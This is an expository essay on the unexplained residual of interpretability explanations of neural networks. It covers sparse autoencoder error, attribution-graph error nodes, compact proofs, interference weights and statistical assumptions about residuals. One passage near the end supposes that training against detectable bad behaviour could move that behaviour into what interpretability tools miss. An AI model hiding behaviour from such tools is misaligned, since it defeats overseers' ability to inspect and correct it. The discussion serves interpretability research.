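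Leaving out the nonlinear error also reduces the network's accuracy. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the network recovered some of the accuracy it had lost, roughly in proportion to that part's size.

A larger SAE may not reduce the nonlinear error much. In the middle layers, this error stayed about the same as the number of features grew, if the number of active features was held fixed. In other layers it fell slightly. A better choice of active features reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5%, but hardly affected the nonlinear part. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* found a larger improvement, but used a different search, different SAEs and a different measure of error.

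Engels and colleagues had more success with information from earlier in the network. They used the outputs of SAEs on the preceding layer's components to predict 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error and up to about 10% of the total error. At least a little of one SAE's error is therefore computation that other SAEs already capture. These results don't show whether the rest has a short description.

### Error nodes

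Some methods show the remainder instead of discarding it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this in Anthropic's attribution graphs. The graphs use a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces a network's feed-forward blocks with features that are easier to interpret. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones.

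A network with its blocks replaced in this way is not a very close copy of the original, partly because errors compound from layer to layer. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the replacement network's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

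Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a corrected copy for each prompt they want to explain. They keep the attention patterns and some scaling factors at their values from the original run, and add back whatever the transcoder missed in each block. The copy's activations and scores then match the original exactly. The graph shows the active features, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and these corrections, called error nodes. Arrows lead from an error node to the features and outputs it influences, but none lead into it, so the graph shows how much an error contributes but not how the network computed it.

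The exact match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because any explanation would match exactly with a suitable error node. For example, at the input (+1, −1, +1), the explanation g = 2a gives 2 and the network gives 0.5, so the error node is −1.5. If b changes to +1 and the error node stays at −1.5, the network's score rises to 3.5, but the corrected explanation still gives 0.5.

Ameisen and colleagues make the same point, and compare the corrected copy to an approximation that is exact at one point and gets worse further away. They test their graphs by changing features in the original network and checking whether the effects match the graphs' predictions. The effects generally matched qualitatively, with some deviations.

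Graphs also leave out computation that error nodes do not account for. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues think it mainly affects where the model attends, which the method holds fixed and does not explain. They also remove the less important nodes to make the graphs readable, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

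Researchers outside Anthropic can examine error nodes too. The public software package *circuit-tracer* computes their direct effects along with those of features and tokens.

### What the error nodes carry

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary report on a 2025 AI Safety Camp project, examines error nodes in a subject-verb agreement task. The team gave Gemma-2 2B sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". Their circuits consisted of SAE features and error nodes. Replacing the residual stream's error nodes with averages did much more damage than replacing those of the attention and feed-forward blocks, as earlier work on such circuits had also found.

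The report also shows how much these measurements depend on the choice of prompts. One circuit of about a thousand nodes seemed to retain 83% of the full model's performance on average, but that average included some extreme values from prompts on which the model had hardly any preference. Without these prompts, the average fell to 53%. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and almost completely failed on the other half.

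The team hypothesizes that the error nodes contain intermediate steps in computing later features. An SAE trained on a single layer could miss a feature that several layers build together. One piece of evidence is that copying the error from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse, moved the model towards the verb form of the sentence the error came from. If that result holds up, the error contains information about the subject, and an explanation that discards it leaves out part of how the model solves the task.

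A reader of the report suggested that restoring the error might instead help simply because it makes the activation normal again, since an SAE's reconstruction may be unlike anything that the later layers normally receive. The team replied that this would not easily explain why a copied error favours a particular verb form, and the reader agreed, though both effects could be at work. Separating the linear from the nonlinear error would help settle this, but the team had not yet tried it. The results also come from only one task and one model.

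### Small errors and wrong explanations

An explanation can have small error nodes and still be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small Boolean model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder gave the right outputs but hid how the model computed them, because it replaced a computation of several successive steps with a sum of one-step computations.

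Something similar could happen with the three-input network. Suppose one layer computes ac and the next multiplies the result by b. A transcoder might have a single feature for abc that reads directly from the inputs. The transcoder's error would be zero, but the graph would not show that the network computes ac first.

The usual preference for few active features can encourage this, since it favours a single feature for abc over one for ac and another for abc. The paper also presents preliminary evidence from language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes produced sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

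An SAE can likewise have an error of zero and still have the wrong directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that all lie along one direction v. An SAE can rebuild them from two features that point mostly sideways, one to the left and one to the right:

cos θ · v + sin θ · u

cos θ · v − sin θ · u

Here u is perpendicular to v. When both features are equally active, their components along u cancel and only the component along v remains. If θ is 80 degrees, each feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.17 to v. A second SAE can do the same with a direction perpendicular to both u and v in place of u. Its features then have a cosine similarity of 0.03 to those of the first, yet both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly.

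## Remainders with no known shorter description

Letting the explanation use b and abc removed the whole residual of g = 2a. In a large network, we could keep adding terms, each removing a little more of the residual, until the explanation was as long as the list of weights. "Noise" could therefore also mean detail that has no description shorter than itself.

### Compression

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x of zeros and ones is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, whatever x is. Mathematicians call a string random in this sense if K(x) is about as large as the length of x. Most strings are random in this sense, and fewer than one in a million has a program 20 bits shorter than the string.

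Take the explanation 2a + b of the three-input network. The residual is 0.5abc, which is always 0.5 or −0.5, and in the order of the table of inputs its signs are

+ − − + − + + −

Eight coin tosses could easily give this sequence, yet "multiply a, b and c" describes it completely. Eight signs are too few for the description to save any space, so imagine a network with 20 binary inputs whose residual is also 0.5 or −0.5. It has 1,048,576 signs, one for each possible input.

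| The signs are | What one has to write down | Length, apart from a short fixed program |
|---|---|---|
| The product of three of the inputs | Which of the 1,140 possible triples it is | About 10 bits |
| The same product, but reversed on a scattered tenth of the inputs | The triple and the exceptions | About 492,000 bits |
| Without any pattern | Every sign | 1,048,576 bits |

In the middle row, the triple is structure and the exceptions are a candidate for noise, but someone has to find the triple before they can separate the two. A researcher who correlated the signs in the top row with each of the 20 inputs, and then with the product of each of the 190 pairs, would get exactly zero all 210 times. These results would rule out 210 simple patterns without helping the researcher identify the actual one.

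A cleverer test cannot settle the matter for good either. Chaitin proved that every formal system of proof has a limit L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above L, even though nearly all long strings do. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write that L is often no more than a few thousand bits. A researcher can prove that a remainder has structure by producing a shorter description of it, but cannot prove that a remainder of a million bits has none, and so can claim only that it has "no known shorter description".

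Trained networks can also have surprisingly low Kolmogorov complexity. The training program, the data and the seed together describe the weights, provided the hardware rounds the same way each time. If a short program can generate the data too, as it can for arithmetic tasks, then a few pages of code describe the whole network, including every residual of every explanation. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a large network that learned board games from rules and a learning algorithm that are both simple to describe. By this measure, hardly any of the network's detail is random, but the short description doesn't help someone explain the network, because recovering the weights from it means training the network again.

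### Randomness for a limited observer

Cryptographers define randomness by what an observer can work out in a reasonable time. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string, which no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the seed's length. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on the assumption that they do. JAX, a machine learning library, makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

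Suppose a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits. The output's Kolmogorov complexity is at most 128 bits plus the length of the program. Someone who knows the seed, or has time to try all 2¹²⁸ seeds, can predict every bit, but to anyone else the bits appear to have no pattern.

Suppose the 20-input network gets the signs of its residual from such a generator, with the seed hidden in its weights. A researcher can still obtain any sign by running the network. But unless they find the seed, they can't compress the list of signs, and no efficient test of the list would distinguish this network from one whose signs really have no pattern.

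Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes the observer's limits into account. Among all programs P that assign probabilities to the data and run within a time limit T, they look for the one with the smallest total

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(x))

The second term is the number of bits needed to record the data x using the program's probabilities. For the best program, the first term is called the epiplexity of the data, which is the structure this observer can extract. The second is called the time-bounded entropy, which is what remains unpredictable to the observer. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A simple repeating pattern has little of either. If the exceptions in the middle row of the table fall at random, the epiplexity is the length of the short program that contains the triple, and the entropy is close to 492,000 bits.

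They prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity for any efficient observer. Its Shannon entropy, which ignores computing time, would be only 128 bits in the example above. The border between structure and randomness therefore depends on the observer's time limit T, and an observer with more time may find structure where another saw only noise.

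Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity to compare sets of training data, so applying it to the residual of an explanation would be a new use. They define it for a probability distribution over data and estimate it by training neural networks. A rough estimate is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. A low estimate for a residual would show that those networks had learned little from it. Other networks, or the same ones with more training, might learn more.

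### Structureless noise in compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a remainder of this kind while trying to prove that small networks work. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a different seed, to return the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

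Running a network on every input proves its accuracy, but takes a very long calculation. A shorter proof can use an explanation of how the network works, in this case that it attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. The proof then has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, so that the resulting figure is a guaranteed minimum. Gross and colleagues built 102 kinds of proof, including these four:

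| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Treat the three paths through the network separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also reduce the attention scores to their main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Also bound the rest of the attention scores without multiplying it out | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The rows all describe the same networks and differ only in the proof used, and therefore in how much has to be covered by worst-case assumptions.

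The drop to 31.6% comes from what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The network computes its attention scores from a product of four matrices. In the model they studied most closely, a single pattern dominates this product, with a strength of about 7,440 against 15 for the next strongest. This pattern gives larger numbers more attention. They removed the leading patterns from each of the four matrices and found that the remaining entries roughly followed a bell curve. The product of these four remainders has little effect. It changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85, while raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7.

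However, finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices. A proof that avoids this must allow for the worst case, in which the errors in one matrix line up with those in the next to do the most damage. Multiplying together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector gives a bound of 43. A bound that takes computation proportional only to the number of weights is 97, and a cruder one is 2,732. The best bound that Gross and colleagues found without multiplying out all four matrices was 5.67. They speculate that in many cases there is no short description that a person could read of why such errors don't build up.

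They also checked whether the remainders were as structureless as they looked by replacing the entries of all four with random values from the same distribution, 100 times over. With the random values, the largest change in the difference between two scores averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. With the real remainders it was 1.85, about four standard deviations higher, so the remainders had structure. The bell curves did not show this structure because a bell curve shows how often each value occurs, not where it is in the matrix.

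The errors were larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that this follows from the task. When the largest of four numbers is high, the gap between it and the second largest is usually wider, so an error in the attention scores is less likely to change the answer. If they are right, training did affect this remainder, by leaving the larger errors where they reduce accuracy least.

In a later interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross separated noise that does nothing from noise that comes from parts of the network that other inputs need. Further training might suppress the first kind, and he was advising projects that tried this. The second kind can't be removed by simply deleting its source, and the difficulty there is showing, with little computation, that many directions in the network barely overlap. Random directions in a high-dimensional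 space almost always have little overlap, but being certain requires checking every pair, and 10,000 directions make about 50 million pairs. Gross would prefer to rearrange the directions systematically so that one argument covers all of them. He had met no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, and was also interested in average-case estimates, which give up the guarantee that a proof provides.

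Some later work has extended the method or reduced what it leaves unexplained. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) constructs compact proofs for networks that learn the operations of mathematical groups. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) deals with the feed-forward block of networks that add numbers modulo some other number. Earlier explanations had treated this block as a black box or described it by running every input, which gives little insight and is impossible for larger inputs. The paper describes the block as performing numerical integration, which approximates an integral by a sum. Before the paper proposed this description, the block was a remainder with no known shorter description.

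*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a way to find circuits with provable guarantees, but it relies on neural network verification software that is still too limited to provide them for large, state-of-the-art models.

### Connections without a function

Researchers also call part of a network noise because it does nothing useful, whether or not it has a short description. The clearest measurements come from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), a Transformer Circuits Thread note by Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic.

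Networks usually represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap. Suppose a network stores a, b and c as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Reading off the direction for a then gives

a − 0.5b − 0.5c

Anything that uses a now also receives half of b and half of c with the sign reversed. Such accidental connections can be interference weights, which Turner and colleagues define as linear interactions between interpretable components that pass through the low-dimensional residual stream and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

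Turner and colleagues studied a one-layer network with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, which share a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. They replaced its feed-forward block with a transcoder and an error term, then multiplied out the matrices to get the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every other unit it reaches. This gives about 331 million virtual weights, roughly a hundred for each original parameter.

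One of these connects the token "IN" to the token "utions" and is the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output. In the training data "utions" never follows "IN", and whenever this weight changed the output on that data, it made the prediction worse. The network can still complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which "E" follows "IN". The direct path from the current token and its position, the attention path and the feed-forward path each give their highest score to a different wrong token, but "E" is the one continuation that scores fairly highly on all three.

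Turner and colleagues measure two properties of a virtual weight. Its effectiveness is the size of its effect on the output probabilities, which they estimate as

½ × average over inputs of Var(contribution to the scores)

where the variance runs over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. This approximates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight that adds w to the score of a single token with probability p, the expression on one input is ½w²p(1 − p). A weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 therefore scores 0.0002, whereas a weight of 0.5 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.026, about 130 times as much. This is how the largest weight from "IN" can have an effectiveness about a thousand times lower than the most effective ones. Ranked by effectiveness, the connection from "IN" to "E" comes second,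 behind "T".

A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when one removes the weight. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct next token. Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of text, because the same weight usually lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss on new text by about 0.01 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats, rounded to 0.1 in the note. The remaining 15% of the 331 million virtual weights is still about 50 million, roughly 17 times the number of parameters in the original network.

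The weights' effectiveness varies by about ten orders of magnitude without a gap, so it does not divide them neatly into signal and noise. The most effective weights were all helpful, and the best of them were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Further down, helpful and harmful weights were mixed together. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, although many of the effects were too small to be sure of their sign. Turner and colleagues suspect that the same network would look simpler in terms of other units, such as parts of speech instead of single tokens. If so, some of the detail that is now hard to summarize comes from the choice of units.

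A weight that makes a network less accurate still affects its output. Suppose the correct score for some task is 2a + b and the three-input network has learned 2a + b + 0.5abc. The last term makes every answer wrong by 0.5, but it also accounts for 5% of the variance of the network's score. An explanation that omits the term can't predict that score exactly, because it describes a more accurate network than the real one.

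Calling such a term noise is therefore a judgement about its function, and depends on the loss and the inputs. The same weight could be helpful on texts where "utions" often followed "IN". Calling it noise also doesn't imply that it lacks a short description. All 331 million virtual weights follow from the 2.9 million parameters and the transcoder, so the harmful ones are at least as compressible as the rest. Conversely, a network could need the signs that came from a pseudorandom generator, for instance to encrypt something, even though no observer with limited computing power could find a shorter description of them.

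### How much to explain

Researchers have to decide how much of the remainder to explain. In *Dmitry's Koan*, Vaintrob argues that one can interpret a network only at some level of precision, and that researchers should state which. At a coarse enough level, counts of short word sequences account for most of what a large language model has learned, as measured by the loss, but hardly anyone would accept them as an explanation of the model. At the finest level, an explanation would have to include every accident of training.

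Vaintrob also doubts that an explanation should include everything that lowers the loss. A network may memorise a line from an obscure piece of fan fiction, which lowers the loss whenever that line appears. He thinks the explanation need only mention that the network has memorised some passages like this. To set the level of precision, he suggests choosing a loss value and repeating the experiment on a weaker version of the network with that loss, such as an earlier training checkpoint.

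The essay *lurking in the noise* argues against ignoring the remainder. In its hypothetical example, a biologist's model of a bacterium explains 90% of the variation in how much protein each RNA molecule yields. The other 10%, which looks like noise, comes from the way RNA folds. One folded molecule opens above 40 °C and starts the production of proteins that protect against heat, so the bacterium survives a sterilisation that the model predicted would kill it. Evolution had acted on the whole organism, including the parts the model left out.

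According to the essay, training does the same to networks. If a network packs eight features into three dimensions, at the corners of a twisted cube, there are 2,520 ways to assign the features to the corners. Each assignment makes different features interfere, and the essay predicts that training will pick one in which the interference is useful. It concludes that in a sufficiently capable and dangerous model, the noise would be dangerous too.

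A commenter objected that evolution doesn't optimise pathogens to kill their hosts, since they need hosts to spread, and the author conceded the point. Optimisation likewise shapes a network's remainder towards whatever training rewards, which may not be what an observer fears.

The two experiments support a weaker claim than the essay's. In the one-layer network, training ensured that the most effective weights were helpful but left many harmful interference weights in place, so it does not make all interference useful. In the network that finds the largest of four numbers, the errors seem to be concentrated where they do little damage. Both results fit the idea that training corrects a detail to the extent that it affects the loss. By the same reasoning, if developers penalise a network for bad behaviour that their interpretability tools can detect, training may move the behaviour into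 the part that the tools miss, as the essay warns. Neither experiment tested this, because neither network was trained with such a penalty.

Vaintrob's use of the loss as a measure of precision has a weakness, because the loss is an average and can hide rare, large errors. If leaving out a remainder raises the average loss by 0.01 nats per token, it might raise the loss by 0.01 nats on every token, or by 10 nats on one token in a thousand and not at all on the others. An increase of 10 nats divides the probability of the correct token by about 22,000. Either remainder may be small enough to leave out of an account of how a network usually completes sentences, but someone who wants to rule out a rare and dangerous response has to check the remainder's largest effects as well as its average effect.

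## Which assumptions about residual errors hold

Standard errors, significance tests and error bars rest on assumptions about the error term. James et al. assume that it has mean zero and is independent of the recorded inputs. *Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on statistical stand-ins for computer simulations, describes a further typical assumption, that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same variance everywhere. For the residual r(x) of a fixed network, some of these assumptions hold automatically, but independence holds only if the residual is constant.

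| Assumption about the residual | Verdict for a fixed network |
|---|---|
| Its mean is zero | Least squares guarantees it, if the explanation may include a constant |
| It is uncorrelated with the explanation | Least squares guarantees it, on the inputs used for the fit |
| It is independent of the explanation | The way researchers draw the inputs can supply it; needs testing |
| It is independent of the whole input | Impossible, unless the residual is constant |
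| Its variance is the same everywhere | Needs testing |
| It follows a normal distribution | Needs testing |
| Its values on different sampled inputs are independent | Independent draws of the inputs supply it |
| The residuals of different components are independent | Needs testing |

### Mean zero and no correlation

Least squares chooses the coefficients of an explanation to make the average squared residual as small as possible. Let t be any term whose coefficient it may choose, for instance a. Raising that coefficient by a small amount δ changes the average squared residual by

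−2δ × average(rt) + δ² × average(t²)

If average(rt) were not zero, a small δ of the right sign would make this change negative, so the fit would not be the best. So average(rt) is zero for every term at the best fit. Taking t = 1, the constant, shows that the residual has a mean of zero, and taking t = a then shows that it is uncorrelated with a. Since the explanation is a sum of such terms, the residual is also uncorrelated with the explanation.

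This is also why the variances of g = 2a and its residual, 4 and 1.25, add up to the network's 5.25. The variances don't add up for the poorly fitted explanation g = 3.5a, whose variance of 12.25 is more than twice the network's.

That explanation was fitted to two inputs. Its residual was zero on both, and so uncorrelated with everything. The guarantee covers only the inputs used in the fit, and over all eight inputs average(ra) is −1.5.

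Many explanations of networks don't come from least squares, so their residuals can have a nonzero mean or be correlated with the explanation's predictions. If a component always adds about 3 to the score and a researcher ablates it by setting it to zero, the residual will average about 3. Training an SAE with a penalty on large activations tends to make its activations slightly too small, so its error is correlated with its reconstruction. For a single score, researchers can fix both problems by using least squares to fit a constant and a multiplier, replacing the prediction g with α + βg.

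Even then, the properties hold only for the quantity that was fitted. At a = +1, the three-input network's scores average exactly 2, as g = 2a predicts. At temperature 1, a score of 2 gives "yes" a probability of 88%, but the four actual probabilities average 83%. The residual has mean zero for the scores but not for the probabilities, because the function that converts scores to probabilities is nonlinear.

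### Independence from the input

Suppose that r is a function of the whole input x, and also independent of x. Let A be the event that r(x) falls in some chosen range. Because x determines r(x), A is also an event about x. Independence means that the probability of an event about r and an event about x occurring together is the product of their probabilities. A can play both parts, so

P(A) = P(A and A) = P(A) × P(A) = P(A)²

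If the residual r(x) is independent of the input x, it is also independent of itself, because x determines it. Let A be the event that r(x) is at most some number m. Then P(A) = P(A)², so P(A) is either 0 or 1. As m increases, P(A) rises from 0 to 1, so it must jump at a single number, and the residual equals that number with probability 1. If its mean is also zero, the residual is zero and the explanation is exact.

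In the three-input example, r is 1.5 on two of the eight input combinations, so P(r = 1.5) is 1/4. Independence would require this probability to equal its square, 1/16, so independence does not hold.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, study what regression can still deliver when nobody assumes that the fitted formula is right. They split the observed response into three parts:

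Y = fitted formula + η(x) + ε

Here ε is noise in Abu-Mostafa's sense, and η(x), called the nonlinearity, is the gap between the fitted formula and the true average response at x. By construction, η is uncorrelated with each term in the formula. The noise ε is uncorrelated with every function of x, which is a stronger condition. Full independence from x is stronger still, and it isn't assumed for ε.

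For a fixed network with the whole input recorded, ε is zero, so the residual r equals η. It can't satisfy even the middle-level assumption, because r is itself a function of x. If r were uncorrelated with every function of x, it would be uncorrelated with itself, and its variance would be zero.

A residual can be independent of part of the input. The explanation g = 2a leaves the residual b + 0.5abc, which takes the values 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 equally often whether a is +1 or −1. The residual is therefore independent of a and of the explanation, and someone who knows only a can correctly treat it as random error. This depends on b and c being fair and drawn independently of a.

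A small change to the network removes it. Let the score be 2a + b + ab, so that the residual of 2a is

r = (1 + a)b

The residual has mean zero and is uncorrelated with a, but it is always 0 when a is −1 and either 2 or −2 when a is +1. An explanation that gives the same formula for both values of a is therefore exact when a is −1 and off by 2 when a is +1. Checking that the residual is uncorrelated with the explanation would not detect this difference, but comparing the residual's spread at different values of the explanation would.

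### When the inputs change

An independence that the input distribution supplies can disappear when the distribution changes. Keep the original network, f = 2a + b + 0.5abc, and suppose that in some new set of prompts b always equals a. Since a² is 1, the score becomes

f = 3a + 0.5c

and the residual of g = 2a becomes a + 0.5c. The average squared residual is still 1.25. The variance of the score has risen from 5.25 to 9.25, so the share that g accounts for, 1 − 1.25/9.25, has risen from 76% to 86%. Both figures suggest that the explanation works as well as before or better. Yet the error is now systematic. It averages 1 when a is +1 and −1 when a is −1, and a coefficient of 3 instead of 2 would reduce the average squared residual to 0.25.

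The table shows the same network and explanation for other degrees of agreement between a and b, with c still independent of both.

| Inputs on which b equals a | Average squared residual of 2a | Share of variance accounted for | Average residual at a = +1 | Best coefficient of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 0% | −1 | 1 |
| 50% (the original draw) | 1.25 | 76% | 0 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 83% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
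| All | 1.25 | 86% | 1 | 3 |

Only the last two columns show the problem, and a researcher can fill them in by refitting the explanation on the new prompts. The average squared residual doesn't show it, and the share of variance mostly reflects how much the score varies.

Buja and colleagues prove the corresponding result for linear regression, that the best coefficients depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true average response is not linear in the inputs. Two studies that fit the same formula to the same variables can therefore find different coefficients even if neither contains an error. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) attributes the complication to the combination of a wrong formula and random inputs. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the argument to other fitted formulas, whose parameters also need adjusting depending on where the inputs fall.

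Buja and colleagues point out that a narrow range of inputs can also make a misfit hard to detect. For example, the probability of "yes" at temperature 1 is close to the straight line 0.5 + 0.25f near f = 0. The line is off by only 0.003 at f = 0.5, but at f = 3.5 it gives 1.375, which is off by 0.40 and impossible for a probability. A researcher who tested the straight-line explanation only on prompts with scores near 0 would see almost no error.

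### Equal variance

The ordinary standard error of a fitted coefficient assumes that the residual has the same variance at every input. For an explanation with a constant and one term t, measured from its average, the formula is

variance of the coefficient = s² / sum(t²)

where s² is the residual variance pooled over all inputs. The sandwich estimator, which Buja and colleagues trace to the statistician Halbert White, uses each input's own squared residual instead:

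variance of the coefficient = sum(t²r²) / [sum(t²)]²

White introduced the sandwich standard error for regressions whose errors have unequal variances. He also showed, though this is less well known, that it remains valid in large samples when the regression formula is wrong and the inputs are random. Buja and colleagues show that it remains valid even when there is no noise, so it applies to a fixed network.

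How much the choice matters depends on the inputs. The network 2a + b + ab has a residual of 0 when a = −1 and of 2 or −2 when a = +1. Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 inputs to estimate the coefficient of a, where b is equally likely to be −1 or +1 and is independent of a.

| Share of inputs with a = +1 | Ordinary standard error | Sandwich standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| 50% | 0.045 | 0.045 |
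| 90% | 0.100 | 0.033 |

In the first row, the ordinary formula understates the uncertainty by a factor of three, because the errors occur on the rarer kind of input and the pooled variance averages them over all inputs. In the last row, it overstates the uncertainty by the same factor. In the middle row, it is correct even though the variances are just as unequal, so a violated assumption does not always make the formula wrong.

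Buja and colleagues found discrepancies of this kind in a regression of homelessness on the characteristics of 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. For the percentage of industrial buildings, the ordinary standard error was 0.32 and the sandwich estimate was 0.59, so an effect that had seemed clear became doubtful. For median income, the ordinary standard error was larger, at 0.19 against 0.11. These data presumably contain real noise as well as misfit, so the example shows only that the choice of formula matters in practice.

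They recommend either the sandwich estimator or a bootstrap that resamples whole observations, each input together with its output. Méloux and colleagues used this kind of bootstrap to resample prompts. A different bootstrap keeps the inputs in place and shuffles the residuals among them, which makes sense only if every residual could have occurred at every input. In the network 2a + b + ab, shuffling could move a residual of 2 to an input with a = −1, giving it a score of 0, but the network's score there is always −2.

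Equal variance is a poor default assumption for SAE errors, because the size of an error is largely predictable from the activation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* finds that error size is less predictable for larger SAEs, and suggests that a larger share of their error comes from sources other than missing features.

### Normal shape

A fixed network's residual need not be normally distributed. In the main example, the residual has four possible values and a standard deviation of 1.12. A normal error with this standard deviation would be larger than 3 in size about 0.7% of the time, but the actual residual is never larger than 1.5 in size.

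The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose the residual is zero on 999 inputs in 1,000, and 10 or −10 on the remaining one. Its standard deviation is 0.32, and a normal error with that standard deviation would practically never exceed 1.3. A worst-case bound based on the normal distribution would therefore miss an error of 10.

A residual can be approximately normal when it is the sum of many independent terms, none of which dominates. That might happen when an explanation leaves out hundreds of minor components. Plotting the residuals is a useful check, but a plot that looks normal is weak evidence. Buja and colleagues cite a result by Mammen that, in a regression with many terms, the fitted residuals look roughly as the model assumes, whatever the true errors are like.

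Fitted residuals can look closer to a bell curve than the underlying errors do, because fitting mixes the errors together. Suppose a researcher fits 900 coefficients to 1,000 observations with independent errors of equal variance, and each observation has the same influence on the fit. Only 10% of the variance of each residual comes from that observation's own error. The other 90% comes from the errors of other observations, and a sum of so many small contributions tends towards a bell curve. An SAE or transcoder has far more than 900 parameters, though its training also uses far more data. Computing the residuals on inputs not used in the fit removes this source of mixing.

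### Errors of several components

Researchers often explain a network one component at a time and then combine the explanations. If n components add their outputs together, and each explanation has an error with mean zero and standard deviation s, the standard deviation of the total error is

s × √(n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

where ρ is the correlation between any two of the errors. The bracket is the design effect for prompts from a shared template, with components in place of prompts. Scientists combine independent measurement errors by the special case ρ = 0, in which the squares add, and *Combined Standard Uncertainty*, a set of course notes on measurement, mentions that correlated quantities need a different formula.

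| Correlation between errors | Total for 16 components with error 0.1 each | Total for 100 components with error 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 1.6 | 10 |

A correlation of 0.2 is easy to overlook in a plot of two components' errors, but compared with uncorrelated errors, it doubles the typical total error for 16 components and more than quadruples it for 100. Errors with a nonzero mean accumulate even faster. If each of 16 explanations is too low by 0.1 on average, the total is too low by 1.6 on average, even if the errors are independent.

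Correlations between components' errors also depend on the input distribution. Suppose the three-input network has one component that computes 2a + b and another that computes 0.5abc, and a researcher explains the first as 2a and the second as 0. The errors are b and 0.5abc, which are uncorrelated in the original distribution, so their variances add up to 1.25. Making c depend on a changes this correlation without changing the size of either error. If c always equals a, the second error becomes 0.5b, so the errors always have the same sign and the average square of their sum is 2.25. If c always equals -a, the second error becomes -0.5b, so the errors partly cancel and the average is 0.25.

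Researchers can run a fixed network on as many inputs as their computing budget allows and record every component's error on each input. They can then measure the correlations between errors, or just the total error, instead of assuming a value. The formula covers only errors that add up. An error in an early layer also changes the inputs to later layers, and its effect on the score can be larger or smaller than the error itself.

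### Significance tests without random error

Residuals on independently drawn inputs are independent, because each residual is a function of its own input. This doesn't apply to tokens from the same text or prompts from the same template, which aren't drawn independently. Even with independent inputs, the residual can still follow a pattern. In the main example, reversing b reverses the sign of the residual, and reversing a and c together leaves it unchanged, so one known value determines three others.

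*Metamodels for Computer-based Engineering Design* (Simpson, Peplinski and colleagues, 2001) discusses the simple formulas that engineers fit to computer simulations. It separates a formula's misfit from random error, which is zero in a deterministic simulation. Least-squares inference assumes independent normal errors with equal variance, and there is no reason to expect misfit to meet those conditions. The paper lists several published studies that reported the usual tests anyway. It cites Sacks and colleagues for the view that, for a deterministic simulation, measures of uncertainty based on the residuals have no obvious statistical meaning and repeating a run is pointless.

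Suppose a researcher who hasn't thought of b runs the three-input network on all eight inputs and fits a constant, a and abc to the outputs. The fitted coefficient of abc is 0.5, which is exactly correct. An F-test, the usual test of whether a term belongs in a regression, divides the variation that the term accounts for by the leftover variation per spare observation. The ratio is 2/(8/5) = 1.25, with a p-value of about 0.31, so abc would not count as significant even though it is part of the network's function.

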